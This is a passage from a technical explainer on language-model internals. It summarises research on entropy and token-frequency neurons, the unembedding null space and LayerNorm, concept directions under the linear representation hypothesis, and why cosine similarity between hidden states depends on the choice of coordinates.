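They then examined which directions of the hidden state these neurons write to, using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. The decomposition sorts the directions by how strongly the matrix stretches them, and the stretch factors are the singular values. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop sharply to near zero around number 755 of 768, which leaves the dozen or so barely read directions from the previous section. This is surprising because the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257, so it has room to use every direction. In the last layer, the neurons with the largest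 share of their output vector in this null space also acted mostly through the divisor.

Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some numbers to zero, may partly explain the null space. It encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They think dropout may therefore encourage entropy neurons, though models trained without it could still have them.

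Entropy neurons were also found in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. About 80% of their effect came through the divisor in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma. Comparing them to a temperature setting is misleading in those two families, because there they mostly change logits directly.

### When entropy neurons fire

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely is 11.2378, in the final layer of GPT-2 small. They capped its activation at its average and compared the model's loss with and without this cap. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly but confidently predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the loss from spiking. The strongest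 entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same pattern.

It makes sense for training to produce such a neuron, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. Suppose the model lowers the probability of its top token from 0.99 to 0.95. If that token is correct, the loss rises by 0.04. If the correct token is another one whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the loss falls by 1.6. In this example, the change lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong in more than about one case in 40.

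A model is most at risk of this kind of overconfidence when text repeats. Attention heads are parallel units that bring in information from earlier positions. If a passage occurs twice, some of them, called induction heads, find what followed the current token the first time, and the model predicts the same continuation with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token pieces of web text and fed both copies to GPT-2 small. Loss and entropy fell considerably in the second copy, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. When they clipped neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%.

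The 70% figure comes from an artificial setting in which entropy was already low. In natural text that repeated a six-token phrase, clipping the same neuron reduced entropy by up to 20%. The other entropy neurons had smaller effects in the duplicated text, and clipping neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 raised entropy slightly, so not every neuron that meets the detection criteria lowers confidence on every input.

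Induction heads help activate neuron 11.2378. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important one to attend only to the first token, as such heads tend to do when idle, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to the repetition itself. However, adding the same average during the first copy of the text had little effect, so the neuron probably also needs input from other components.

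Another neuron, 11.2870, fires mostly on the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying the earlier text is more likely to be wrong. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again, the next name may well be different.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can become less confident by flattening its distribution or by moving its prediction towards each token's overall frequency in text. When the context gives no information about the next token, the best prediction is these overall frequencies, not equal probabilities for all tokens. Raising the temperature moves "the" and a very rare word towards the same probability, whereas moving the prediction towards overall frequencies keeps "the" far more likely.

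Stolfo and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies. They then looked for neurons that control this distance and called them token frequency neurons. These neurons use a direction in the space of logits, not a null space in the hidden state. The direction is the logarithm of each token's frequency minus the average of those logarithms. Adding a positive multiple of it to the logits raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, and adding a negative multiple does the reverse.

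In a test similar to the one with the frozen divisor, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron, restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction, and measured how much of the change in loss remained. For the neurons they selected in Pythia-410M, restoring this component made the change in loss much smaller. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons came from changes along this direction.

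One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, makes common tokens less likely. This moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. On repeated text, the same neuron has the opposite effect on confidence. Clipping it there raised entropy, so its activity had been sharpening the prediction.

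Entropy neurons also change how far a prediction is from the overall token frequencies, and in GPT-2 small they change it more than token frequency neurons do. The two kinds of neuron act differently on the logits, but measuring only entropy or distance from the token frequencies would not distinguish them.

### The weakest directions in Llama 2

GPT-2 small has an unusually clear boundary between the directions that affect its unembedding matrix's output and those that don't. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) sorts the unembedding directions of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by singular value. One singular value is much larger than the rest, and its direction closely tracks token frequency. The others decline only at the very end, so the point where the null space begins is partly a choice. Cancedda called the weakest 5% of directions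 "dark", while Stolfo and colleagues used the weakest 1% in Llama 2 7B.

When Cancedda removed the dark directions from the hidden states of early layers, the loss rose sharply. Removing them at the first position alone was enough to cause this. The sharp rise didn't occur when Cancedda replaced the dark component at every other position with one from an unrelated text. In these layers, the dark directions thus mainly support attention sinks, in which heads with nothing to contribute attend to the first token. Cancedda had expected them to hold long-range information about the text without interfering with next-token prediction.

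This doesn't conflict with the work on entropy neurons, because the large dark vector at the first token disappears in the last few layers, and entropy neurons write after that. But it does mean that a large null-space component doesn't by itself indicate uncertainty. Its role depends on the layer and position. Xu's finding that the weakest 5% of directions can reorder the leading candidates is another reason to call the null space "effective".

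### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on the divisor, they should stop working in a model without one. The GPT-2 models in which Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor with a constant provide a test. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so the team removed them one at a time and fine-tuned briefly after each removal. They also fine-tuned control models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

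The models without LayerNorm predicted text almost as well. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, their loss on a filtered text collection was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. But confidence changed more than accuracy in GPT-2 medium, where average entropy fell by 12% and calibration got worse:

| Model | Version | Entropy | ECE |
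|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Original | 2.86 | 0.019 (corrected) |
| GPT-2 medium | Without LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 2.40 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.36 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL | Without LayerNorm | 2.38 | 0.025 |

The paper gives the original ECE for GPT-2 medium as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the reported confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. With the corrected value, ECE rose by a factor of 1.8, not 18.

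Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three entropy neurons in three versions of GPT-2 medium: the original, a fine-tuned control, and a model without LayerNorm. In the original, ablating them cut entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, the neurons still had large weights and still wrote into the null space, but ablating them caused no measurable change in entropy or loss.

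That result is almost mathematically necessary, because with a constant divisor the whole output step is linear, and a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero can't change the logits. The experiment also shows that these neurons had no other important route. If they had also affected the logits directly, some of their effect would have remained with the divisor held constant.

It is less clear how much of the overconfidence comes from losing these neurons. The three neurons account for about 3% of the entropy in the original GPT-2 medium, whereas entropy fell by 12% in total. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three in the fine-tuned control lowered its average entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more complex. Without LayerNorm, attention and feed-forward blocks receive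 inputs of more varied size, which could also affect confidence.

The evidence is even weaker in GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place lowered entropy more than removing LayerNorm did, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing LayerNorm. ECE rose by only 0.003. Part of the larger change in GPT-2 medium may also come from fine-tuning, since those figures compare the altered model with the original rather than with the control.

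Baroni and colleagues also report that the entropy neurons of GPT-2 XL behaved differently, and that ablating the top three made the model more confident "rather than" less. But they found that ablation lowered entropy in GPT-2 medium too, which means that model also became more confident. It isn't clear whether the wording is a slip or the effect did reverse in GPT-2 XL.

### Why direct attribution misses entropy neurons

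Researchers use direct logit attribution to estimate how much one part of a model contributed to a token's logit. They divide the part's output vector by LayerNorm's actual divisor for that text, then compute the dot product with the token's row. This treats the divisor as independent of that part, so the result for an entropy neuron is close to zero even if the neuron has cut every logit by a tenth.

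Other components have the same problem to a lesser degree. Baroni and colleagues compared the attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 small with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the last hidden state and let the divisor change. The attributions were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect, with an interval of 30% to 66%. The error was 58% in the fine-tuned control and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm, because its output step is linear.

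Removing LayerNorm did not improve another method, attribution patching. This method estimates how the output would change if an internal vector came from a different prompt, using a linear approximation to save computing time. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for some of the method's errors, but these were about as large without it, so they probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

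### Newer models and conflicting information

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They dropped high weight norm as a criterion because, in Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and a large null-space share have a lower weight norm than other neurons. This is reasonable up to a point, because the length of the vector a neuron adds is its weight norm times its activation, and a neuron with small weights can still add a long vector if its activation is large. But a short vector in the null space has almost no effect on the divisor, so low LogitVar and a large null-space share don't by themselves show that a neuron regulates confidence.

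One experiment used prompts that state something false and then start to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from memory, or give another answer. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons switched 2.5% of these other answers to the copied one, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Only 0.4% of answers from memory switched to the copied one, compared with 0.2% for random sets. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons changed more answers overall than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. The result was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where it changed more answers than 91% and 92.5% of random sets, respectively.

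So these neurons reduce copying, as the work on repeated text would suggest, but the effect is small. They also don't act quite like ideal entropy neurons, which would only scale all the logits by the same factor. Tighidet and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely token, and such scaling can't change which token that is, at least in a model like Llama-3-8B that has no biases in its output step. Any answers that changed must have changed because the neurons also affect individual logits.

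The same interaction may matter when a model answers from retrieved documents. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, point out that a correct answer in this setting often relies on induction heads, which copy from the document, and that these heads also activate entropy neurons. A correct answer could therefore look uncertain. In each of three models, ablating the five strongest induction heads typically reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, and ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers. Ablating random heads or neurons had almost no effect.

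But ablating the induction heads raised entropy overall. The heads therefore add more confidence directly than the entropy neurons remove, so copying still makes the model more confident.

Kuleshova and colleagues use this to build a detector of false answers that gives less weight to entropy when the induction heads are active. For Llama 2 7B, it raised AUROC from 0.65 for entropy alone to 0.72 on questions from web searches, but left it at 0.60 on news summaries. The gain doesn't prove that entropy neurons were the problem, because induction-head activity could help without correcting the entropy. On its own, it separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings.

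### Whether entropy neurons explain overconfidence after post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into the kind of assistant most people use, greatly changes a model's confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), high-confidence errors on about 22,000 factual questions rose after post-training from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B and from 97 to 1,366 in Mistral-7B.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. It finds mostly the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weight norms and LogitVar.

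The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The comparison covers the neurons' output weights but not how strongly they fire, and post-training could change their activations by altering earlier layers without changing the output weights. The selection may also have excluded the relevant neurons, because it was limited to the top quarter by weight norm. Tighidet and colleagues found that the candidates in Llama-3-8B have comparatively low norms, and a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the main models in the post-training study. A better test would ablate the neurons in the base and post-trained versions of a model, with and without a frozen divisor, and compare how much entropy changes.

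Even that would cover only single neurons in the last layer. Attention heads and earlier layers can also write into the null space, and a search for a few unusual neurons would miss an effect spread thinly over hundreds of components. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a proxy for confidence. They studied next-token prediction, not whether a model's answers to questions are right.

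## Concepts as directions, and how the angle is measured

In the common reading of the output step, the direction of a hidden state carries its meaning. The best-developed form of this claim is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts such as gender, tense or language as directions. There is good evidence that many concepts have such a direction in the output layer. The angle between two hidden states is a less reliable measure of how similar their meanings are, because it depends on a choice of coordinates that the output probabilities don't fix.

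### A concept as a shared difference between token rows

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people use the hypothesis in at least three senses. It can mean that word pairs that differ only in a given concept all differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can read the concept from a hidden state, or that adding a vector to the hidden state changes that concept and no other. They define the first sense precisely and prove how it relates to the other two.

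A concept, for them, is anything that can change while the rest stays the same. For gender, the pairs are "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", "actor" and "actress". Gender has a direction $g$ among the rows of the unembedding matrix if every such pair differs by a positive multiple of $g$:

$$w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{king}}=\alpha\,g,\qquad \alpha>0$$

The multiple $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair. Reading follows at once from the formula for the ratio of two probabilities:

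$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{queen}}}{p_{\text{king}}}=\alpha\,g\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the dot product, after the final normalisation. Its component along $g$ sets the odds of the female word against the male one in every pair. A probe trained on hidden states may find a different direction from $g$, which comes only from the word pairs. For example, if the French texts in the probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe could use signs of French as evidence for "male".

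Steering needs a different vector from reading. Suppose the rows are "king" (1, 1), "queen" (3, 1), "roi" (3, 2) and "reine" (5, 2). The gender difference is (2, 0) in both languages, and the difference between English and French is (2, 1) for both genders. Adding (2, 0) to the hidden state raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 4 relative to "king", so the model also becomes more likely to switch to French. Adding (2, −4) raises the logit of "queen" by the same amount relative to "king" but not that of "roi", because $2\cdot2+1\cdot(-4)=0$. The direction for reading gender, (2, 0), and the direction for steering it, (2, −4), are 63 degrees apart.

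Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be in both French and Russian. They prove that a vector that steers only one concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's row difference and a zero dot product with the row difference of every concept separable from it.

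### The same logits with different cosines

The main objection to reading meaning from angles is that a model's predictions don't determine them. Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every hidden vector by it, and multiply every token row by the transpose of its inverse. Every logit stays the same:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah)=w\cdot h$$

In two dimensions, $A$ can simply stretch one coordinate of the hidden states by a factor of 4, while the rows shrink by the same factor:

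| Version | Two hidden states | Rows for "cat" and "dog" | Logits in each state | Cosine between the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) and (1, −2) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 5, 4 and 0, −3 | 0 |
| Horizontal stretch | (8, 1) and (4, −2) | (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 2) | 5, 4 and 0, −3 | 0.83 |
| Vertical stretch | (2, 4) and (1, −8) | (2, 0.25) and (1, 0.5) | 5, 4 and 0, −3 | −0.83 |

All three versions make identical predictions. Yet the two hidden states are unrelated in one, similar in another and nearly opposite in the last.

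Norms are just as arbitrary here. The two states have equal norms in the original version, but the state with logits 5 and 4 is nearly twice as long as the other after the horizontal stretch and about half as long after the vertical stretch. The angle between that state and the row for "cat" is zero at first and 56 degrees in both stretched versions. So when we write a logit as the product of two norms and a cosine, the model's predictions fix only the product, and the split between length and angle depends on the coordinates.

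The training loss depends on the hidden vectors and rows only through the softmax probabilities, so Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why ordinary cosines should be meaningful.

The same freedom can make similarity scores meaningless. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict the user's interest from their dot product. People often use cosines between item vectors to find similar items. Training usually penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the dot products, each coordinate of the item vectors can be stretched by any factor, as long as the user vectors shrink to match. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found factors that make the cosine between any two different items exactly zero without changing the recommendations.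 In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable choices of factors gave very different similarities between items.

If the penalty instead applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change the cosines. The paper leaves open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. The penalty selects a solution because its values are small, which doesn't guarantee that its angles are meaningful.

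*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every vector to length 1, the coordinates can't be stretched, because stretching would change those lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their angles. The proof misses special cases, such as vectors that all lie on the two diagonals of a plane, but thousands of learned vectors are unlikely to form such a pattern. The argument matters for language models because they normalise hidden states during training, though not the token rows.

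### Linear properties that the predictions do fix

Some linear properties stay the same under any change of coordinates. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares models that assign the same next-token probabilities to every text. If two such models have hidden vectors with the same number of dimensions, and the hidden vectors and row differences span all of those dimensions, one invertible matrix converts the hidden vectors of one model into those of the other. Otherwise this holds only for the part of the hidden vector that affects the dot products, and the rest can differ in any way.

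A model's predictions determine whether two row differences are parallel, within the directions that affect the output. The difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log odds of one pair are a constant multiple of the log odds of the other in every context. This makes the definition of a concept direction strict. In a text about chess, the odds of "queen" against "king" change from move to move for reasons unrelated to gender, so in any good model the difference between "king" and "queen" can be only approximately parallel, at best, to the one between "man" and "woman".

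Appending the question "Is the text written in English?" may change the relevant part of a model's hidden state by a fixed linear map plus a constant. If it does, a linear probe on the state before the question can predict the model's answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

These theorems require two models to make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are very close but whose hidden representations are highly dissimilar and not related by any linear map.

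Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by how much freedom they tolerate:

| Changes we allow | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Parallel differences, the dimensions a set of vectors spans, whether a linear probe can read a property |
| Rotations, reflections and one common scale factor | All of the above, plus cosines and ratios between norms |
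| Rotations and reflections only | All of the above, plus norms and distances |

They also point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector transform differently, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Stretching one coordinate of the hidden states increases the size of the steering vector's entry for that coordinate and shrinks the probe's weight on it. A cosine between the two is therefore meaningful only if the geometry of the space has already been fixed in some other way.

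### How far normalisation fixes the angles

In a working transformer, normalisation partly determines how angles should be measured. Stretching one coordinate of the raw residual stream changes the root mean square by different factors for different states, and no fixed change to the later weights can undo this. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that after folding the learned gains into the next layer's weights, one can rotate the whole residual stream and multiply it by a single positive number without changing the network's function. Both operations preserve the cosine of the angle between any two vectors.

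There is even less freedom if the gains stay in place. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with RMSNorm the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, provided the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates. With LayerNorm, the signs can only all flip together. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, and no output moved by more than 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the outputs by over 100. The theorem covers only changes that keep the standard form of every layer, not every network with the same outputs.

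So in models with RMSNorm, unlike in the two-dimensional table, these changes preserve the cosine between two raw hidden states. They also preserve the ratio of the states' norms, so both quantities are well-defined properties of the trained network. The changes can still alter the absolute norms by scaling all the raw states by a common factor, if we ignore the tiny constant in the normalisation.

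LayerNorm also makes the angle between raw hidden states ambiguous, because it removes any constant added to every coordinate. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Adding the same large constant to every coordinate of those position vectors would leave the outputs unchanged, but all the raw hidden states would point in almost the same direction. Their cosines are well defined only after subtracting from each state the mean of its coordinates.

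Moving the learned gain from the normalised state into the token rows of the unembedding matrix doesn't change any logit. This is the kind of stretching that Steck and colleagues describe. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different cosines between normalised states if one includes the gain and the other folds it into the matrix.

The vectors inside attention heads can be changed much more freely without affecting the model's output. A head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors by dot product, and in ordinary attention any invertible matrix can transform the queries without changing those dot products, as long as the matching inverse is applied to the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys do not describe what the model computes. They accept that a trained model has only one set of weights, with definite angles, but say these angles are facts about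 one training run, so anyone who wants to generalise from them needs to check that they recur in other runs.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose to replace the ordinary dot product between row differences with one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. They call any such product a causal inner product, and use this one in practice:

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,v$$

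$\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the token rows, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. The formula is equivalent to whitening the rows (transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then taking an ordinary dot product.

Park and colleagues justify using the covariance by assuming, for example, that learning a randomly chosen word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They use the simplest member of the family and say they have no principle for preferring it.

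In the example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the ordinary cosine between the gender difference (2, 0) and the language difference (2, 1) is 0.89, as though the two concepts were closely related. The covariance matrix of the four rows and its inverse are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w)=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the causal inner product of the two differences is zero. Multiplying the gender difference by the inverse gives (2, −4), the vector that steered gender without affecting language. This is useful in practice, because pairs of words are much easier to find than pairs of prompts that differ in one concept only.

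The product also solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. If we multiply all the rows by an invertible matrix, the covariance changes in a way that cancels the multiplication, so the result is the same in every version of the model.

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb endings and translations between languages. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences of all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the average far better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

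The directions could also be used to read concepts from hidden states. The French-to-Spanish direction separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not. In the steering test, adding growing multiples of the gender vector to the last hidden state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same edit made "woman" the top word. Since log odds are linear in the last hidden state, these edits were bound to change them steadily. The experiment tested whether the odds for the target concept changed much more than those for other concepts, and in the examples they did.

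Most separable concepts in Llama 2 were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, so the causal inner product made less difference than one might expect. This near-orthogonality may come from how training starts or from an implicit effect of training. The clearest exception was word frequency, whose direction overlapped with many others until the causal product corrected the overlap. In Gemma 2B, only the causal product reflected the relations between concepts.

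The method covers only concepts with two values, each expressible as a single token, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no row of its own and can't be part of a pair. The theory is about the output step, so it doesn't automatically apply to hidden states in earlier layers.

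### Categories and hierarchies

Being an animal has no natural opposite, so no word pair's difference would give its direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to such features by representing "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. After whitening and a suitable choice of origin, animal words should reach about equally far along this vector, and other words should stay near zero. The length carries information, but it belongs to a concept's vector among the token rows, so it is the same for every text and unrelated to confidence.

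A category with several members is a shape whose corners are the members' vectors. For mammal, bird, reptile and fish, this would typically be a tetrahedron, a simplex with four corners. In a hierarchy, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at a right angle to the vector for "animal", so moving a prediction from animals in general to mammals would leave its overall "animalness" unchanged. The researchers tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

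*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the pattern to how often words occur near one another. It predicts that the direction along which a family of word vectors varies most should separate the broadest branches of the hierarchy, and that directions with successively less variation should separate finer ones. The prediction held in word2vec and in language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

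### Right angles between random vectors

A more basic criticism is that the right angles and simplices would appear in almost any set of vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), also posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this case against both papers by Park and colleagues. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of magnitude around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, so they are almost orthogonal even though they represent nothing. Whitening brings vectors closer to orthogonal by removing the shared directions that make them overlap. The post reports that random, nonsensical categories form simplices just as animal categories do, and that an untrained, random unembedding matrix has the same geometry after whitening.

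The simplices are weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four points in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to lie in one plane. For the same reason, hardly any token in a modern model lies inside the convex hull of the others.

The four-word example has the same weakness. Any two non-parallel vectors could replace the gender and language differences, and their causal inner product would still be zero as long as the vocabulary consisted of the four combinations. The contrast in Gemma 2B also doesn't show that the causal product captures meaning, because whitening would make unrelated random directions look orthogonal too.

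Park and colleagues also found that related concepts were *not* orthogonal, but part of this could come from shared words. For example, "accept" is the starting word of both "accept"–"accepts" and "accept"–"accepted". Even if the rows for all three words were random, the two differences would have a cosine of about 0.5, because both contain the row for "accept".

The test with held-out pairs is much stronger. If the rows were random, the average difference between other male and female words would not predict the difference between "king" and "queen". In Llama 2, held-out pairs lined up with the average difference for nearly every concept. The criticism therefore undermines the evidence from right angles and simplices, but not the evidence that concepts have directions.

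Yao and colleagues take no side in the dispute. They see naming the inner product as progress in itself, because it turns the disagreement into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. That doesn't answer the critics, who accept the inner product but question whether orthogonality under it means anything.

### Narrow cones and outlier dimensions

Unlike random vectors, hidden states often point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine between hidden states from unrelated texts. An average near 0 means the states spread out in all directions, and an average near 1 means they occupy a narrow cone.

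Kawin Ethayarajh described the effect in the 2019 paper *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which compared three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of almost 1. Even two states with a cosine of 0.95 would have been less similar than the average random pair in that layer.

A single coordinate can produce such a cone. The states (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) have a cosine of 0. Changing the third coordinate to 50 in both raises their cosine to 0.99 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three out of hundreds, dominated the cosine in the models they studied. These were mostly not the dimensions that mattered most for the model's behaviour.

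Individual coordinates stand out in the residual stream, even though rotating the axes doesn't change what a network can compute once its gains are folded into its weights. Guda (2026), in a LessWrong post on the geometry of the residual stream, recounts a partial explanation from 2023 work by Elhage and colleagues. They traced most of the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

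Outlier dimensions may also have a use. If a coordinate of the normalised state is always close to 50, it adds about 50 times a token's entry in that coordinate to the token's logit, whatever the text. It therefore works like a bias, which many models otherwise lack in their output step. Iuri Macocco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Outlier Dimensions Favor Frequent Tokens in Language Models* (2025). They found last-layer outlier dimensions in many modern models and traced them to a rule of thumb, which is to predict frequent words. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other dimensions counteract the outliers. So a high cosine between two last-layer states may largely reflect a shared default towards common tokens. (Extreme values at a few positions, such as the first token, are a separate matter that mainly affects norms.)

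Not all transformers have narrow cones. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer found that the larger Pythia models spread their last hidden states fairly evenly because of how training had adjusted the final LayerNorm. This is consistent with the earlier point that the final gain can change cosines considerably. Because the spread differs between models, a cosine threshold for "similar" in one model may not work in another.

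Word frequency also distorts cosines between uses of the same word. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT cosines with human judgments. The cosines understated how similar frequent words were to other instances of the same word and to other words, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

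The directions in which hidden states vary most may not be the ones that decide the next token. Guda measured the angle between the predicted token's row and the main directions of variation across prompts, and it averaged about 84 to 87 degrees over the layers. Guda interprets this as near-orthogonality. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 89 degrees from any one axis, so the predicted token's row may be slightly closer to the main directions than expected by chance. Even so, a cosine that mostly reflects the main directions contains little information about which token the model will choose.

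### Which corrections help

The simplest correction is to subtract the average hidden state over a varied set of texts before computing cosines. This removes a constant offset like the 50 in the example, but a coordinate that varies widely from text to text can still dominate the cosine.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this corrected for rogue dimensions. It also removes the effect of the final gain. If the gain stretches a coordinate by a factor of 4, the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the standardised values don't change. Standardising is probably the best default for cosines between normalised states, but its results depend on the texts used for the averages and would change if someone rotated the coordinates.

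Removing the few directions with the most variance is more drastic. It helps mainly when those directions hold most of the variance, and otherwise it may discard information. Full whitening goes further and gives every direction equal weight, which makes the cosines independent of any invertible change of coordinates. But directions that contain mostly noise then count as much as the rest. The criticism of Park and colleagues also shows that we should expect near-zero cosines after whitening by default, so any result needs a comparison with random or shuffled words.

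Another option is to stop comparing hidden states and compare the logits that they produce. Steck and colleagues recommend this for recommender systems, where it means comparing users by their predicted interests instead of their vectors. For a language model without output biases or a soft cap, we can take the logits from two hidden states $h$ and $h'$, subtract each set's average, and compute the dot product over all $V$ tokens:

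$$\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)(z'_t-\bar z')=V\,h^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,h'$$

The right-hand side contains the same covariance matrix as the causal inner product, but not inverted, because $h$ and $h'$ are hidden states rather than token rows. The remedies of Steck and colleagues and of Park and colleagues therefore lead to the same cosine between hidden states, apart from the subtracted average. This cosine doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates or on a sample of texts.

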